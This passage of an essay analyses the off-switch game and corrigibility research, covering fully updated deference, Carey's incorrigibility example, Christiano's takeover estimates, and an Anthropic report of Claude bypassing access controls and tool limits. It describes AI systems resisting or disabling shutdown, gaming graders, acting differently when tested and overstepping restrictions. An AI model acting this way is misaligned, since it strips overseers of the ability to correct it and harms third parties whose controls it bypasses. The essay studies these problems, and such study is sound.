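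Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI system that lets people shut it down because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. Such a system would often do even better by observing people until it had learned what they know, and it would then have no further reason to defer.

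Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might prefer to disable the switch, find out what the action is worth and then decide for itself. In the garage example, a robot that could learn the truth on its own would expect 6 from doing so, compared with 3.2 from waiting for the fallible owner.

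Their defence is that a robot *should* stop deferring when its judgement is better than the person's. In their example, an autonomous car is driving a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, since the car already has the right destination and the toddler is unlikely to have a good reason to press the switch. The robot in the table that goes ahead at 95% also gets a better result for the owner on average.

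The toddler example is less reassuring if the AI system is far more capable than any adult. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares supervising such a system to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A person who can't follow the system's proposal will make more mistakes when deciding whether to allow it, and the system will probably be more confident. By the game's logic, both give the system less reason to wait.

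A second reply is that even a robot that knows exactly what someone wants may lack facts that the person has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot may then choose something the person knows to be disastrous. For instance, the robot may know that its owner wants to keep only valuable things, but not that the old biscuit tin contains jewellery. A sensible robot would remain uncertain about the value of its action, so it would still have a reason to wait. This reply works as long as people know important things that the robot doesn't and the robot takes that into account.

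### When the robot is confident and wrong

People most need an off switch when the system is confident but wrong. Suppose the garage robot is 95% confident that an action is good, but actions like it are good only 60% of the time. The robot goes ahead, expecting 8.5, and gets −2 on average. Waiting for the fallible owner would have been worth 3.2.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates a related failure with an AI system that is programmed to serve human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is uncertain about the goal because it doesn't know which colour that is, but every goal it considers involves paperclips, so it could keep asking about the colour forever without questioning the plan to make them.

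*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small example. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely goals the person has. The programmers have a 10% chance of making a sign error, in which case the robot assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54.

| What the person wants | True value of the risky action | Value according to the faulty robot |
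|---|---|---|
| Goal 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot is uncertain between the two goals, as Russell recommends, but it prefers the risky action under both. It can only learn from an order to stop which goal the person has, so the order doesn't change what it does. The robot is faulty and the person has goal 1 in 5% of cases, and these cases lower the overall average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average result is negative whatever the person does, even with a shutdown button.

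Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case because it assumes the robot's belief about U is correct. Carey argues that similar failures follow from a wrong prior or discount factor. A wrong model of the person can have the same effect. For example, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot builds the wrong shape whichever sensible move the person makes.

Defenders can answer that the robot should have been uncertain about more things, including its programmers' competence. Carey accepts this would work in principle but doubts anyone could build a robot that reasons about every possible world and every possible goal. Real systems need shortcuts, and the designer would have to choose them without making the kind of mistake the off switch is meant to correct.

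### A switch that doesn't depend on the belief

In the same example, Carey considers a robot programmed to shut down on command, whatever it believes. The person orders the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working robot obeys the first order and scores 1, while a faulty robot takes the first step towards the risky action but scores 0 because the shutdown order stops it. The average score is 0.9, compared with a negative result when the robot decides for itself whether to obey.

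This fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which people can shut it down. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a working robot would then shut down too and do nothing useful. Another proposal, *utility indifference*, gives it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. In the version Carey tests, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding it lowers its expected reward even slightly, but resists if avoiding it raises that reward slightly, so the outcome depends on minor details of the situation.

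Carey concludes that, rather than rely on uncertainty alone, designers should aim for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify rigorously and works even if the prior and the reward function contain large errors. The rest of the system must have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, and ideally a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such systems are feasible within the assistance-game framework but doesn't construct one.

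### What obedience costs

Designers could instead make the robot obey every order, but this can give worse results. As Carey recounts, Milli and colleagues prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot with a correct belief never does worse on average by departing from the person's orders when it judges that better. In the garage example, a robot that is rightly 95% sure earns 8.5 by going ahead, while one that always waits for the fallible owner earns 7.4.

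If the robot's confidence is unjustified and the true probability is 60%, obedience is better by 5.2 (3.2 versus −2). Suppose the robot is always 95% sure, but only sometimes with good reason. Departing from orders is then better on average only if its confidence is justified in more than about 83% of cases. If the action's worst possible outcome were lower than −20, the robot's confidence would have to be justified even more often.

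Milli and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts the person's orders. If the predictions are accurate, it starts acting on its own judgement, and if not, it obeys permanently. This should catch many bad models, but Carey gives a case that it misses. Suppose the person always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software can't distinguish between them. The robot predicts every order correctly, passes the test and then keeps carrying out the worse action.

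Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot less sure than the evidence justifies also makes it less useful, even though it might seem safer. A garage robot that should be 95% sure but stays at 60% will wait unnecessarily and lose 1.1. If the designer holds it at 20%, it will switch itself off and earn nothing. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. This advice is sound, but it doesn't give designers a way to detect overconfidence in their robot.

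### What if there is no fixed goal to infer?

Everything so far assumes that the action has a definite value to the person, even if the robot doesn't know it. Spizzirri (2026) disputes this in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin is right, no utility function can fully represent what people value. On this view, assistance games assume, rather than discover, that people have a utility function, and that assumption is itself a judgement about values.

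Suppose a robot offers to arrange a care home for its owner's elderly father. The owner cares about both the father's safety and his independence, and there may be no fact about which matters more. The owner might agree on some days and refuse on others. An assistance-game robot would treat these changing answers as noise around a fixed preference. If it started out 60% confident that the owner wanted the care home, and assumed that the owner errs one time in five, four agreements and two refusals would raise its confidence to 96%. With the same payoffs as in the garage example, it would then stop waiting for the owner's decision, even though the owner hasn't resolved the conflict.

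One reply is to give the robot several objectives without fixing how to trade them off. Spizzirri considers this an improvement, but points out that the robot still has to choose an action, so it must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision is impractical. The objection to asking seems weaker for off switches, because people can keep a veto over serious decisions without approving every one.

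The objection also depends on Berlin's account of values, which philosophers dispute, and Spizzirri directs it mainly at *closed* specifications, those that no longer change in response to what happens. Such specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, according to the paper. An assistance-game robot is partly open in this sense because it can keep updating its belief about θ for as long as it runs. But the standard model assumes that θ exists and never changes. That assumption is probably close enough to the truth for clearing out a garage, but the owner's uncertainty matters as much as the robot's in decisions about how someone should live.

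### Does training produce a system that wants to help?

In the off-switch game, the robot pursues the person's goal because the researchers define it that way. Developers can't define a large language model's goal like this. They reward certain behaviour during training, and the model may learn to pursue something else that earned the same rewards.

Suppose training has produced a robot that pursues a score, and it scores 10 whenever it clears the garage, whether or not the owner is pleased. The robot is still only 60% sure that the owner wants this. Acting at once scores 10, while waiting for the owner's decision has an expected score of only 6, because an owner who never misjudges would have a 40% chance of stopping it. The robot's uncertainty about the owner's wishes therefore gives it no reason to defer. A penalty of 20 for bypassing the owner would make it wait, but only if it expected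 its designers to notice more than 20% of the time.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking. *Reward hacking* means taking actions that score well but that the designers didn't intend. *Reward seeking* means reasoning about what would score well and then doing it. A reward-seeking model may behave exactly as intended because it expects a grader to catch anything else. In the garage example, a robot that waited only to avoid the penalty would look just like one that cared about the owner's decision.

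In three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By this he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to Field's account of the lectures, the underlying problem is that training rewards models for scoring highly rather than for helping, and they are learning to game the grading. Christiano added that models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour to suit what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

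In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

These probabilities are one expert's judgement, not experimental results. They also concern models trained largely by rewarding high scores, so they don't show that a system pursuing a human goal it was uncertain about would resist correction. But if Christiano is right about the grading, the off-switch argument doesn't apply to those models. Teaching a model to express doubt about what people want wouldn't fix this, because it could learn to express doubt just to score well.

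### When Claude worked around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described real cases in which a restriction should have made Claude, the company's AI model, stop. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

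According to a summary of the report on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, most of the cases were examples of what Anthropic calls *persistence*. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

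A restriction is evidence about what people want, and so is a person reaching for the off switch. Someone who asks for a dataset probably doesn't want it if getting it means bypassing a website's access controls, and an apprentice that was unsure about this should have stopped to ask. Claude's behaviour looks more like that of Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which treats the task as the whole goal and anything in its way as an obstacle.

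However, the cause isn't clear from behaviour alone. Claude may have been pursuing a score, or it may have been trying to help and wrongly concluded that the user wouldn't mind. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which actions and websites were allowed might have prevented some of the failures. That fits the second explanation better. But Anthropic notes that people give unclear instructions every day, and it relies on several layers of protection, including alignment training and classifiers.

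These cases don't test the off-switch game either. Claude is a language model, not a robot with an explicit belief about its user's goal, and a collection of failures can't show how often it stopped when it should have. A direct test would compare otherwise similar models, some of them trained to track their uncertainty about the user's goal, and measure how often each stops at a restriction when nothing suggests that anyone is watching.
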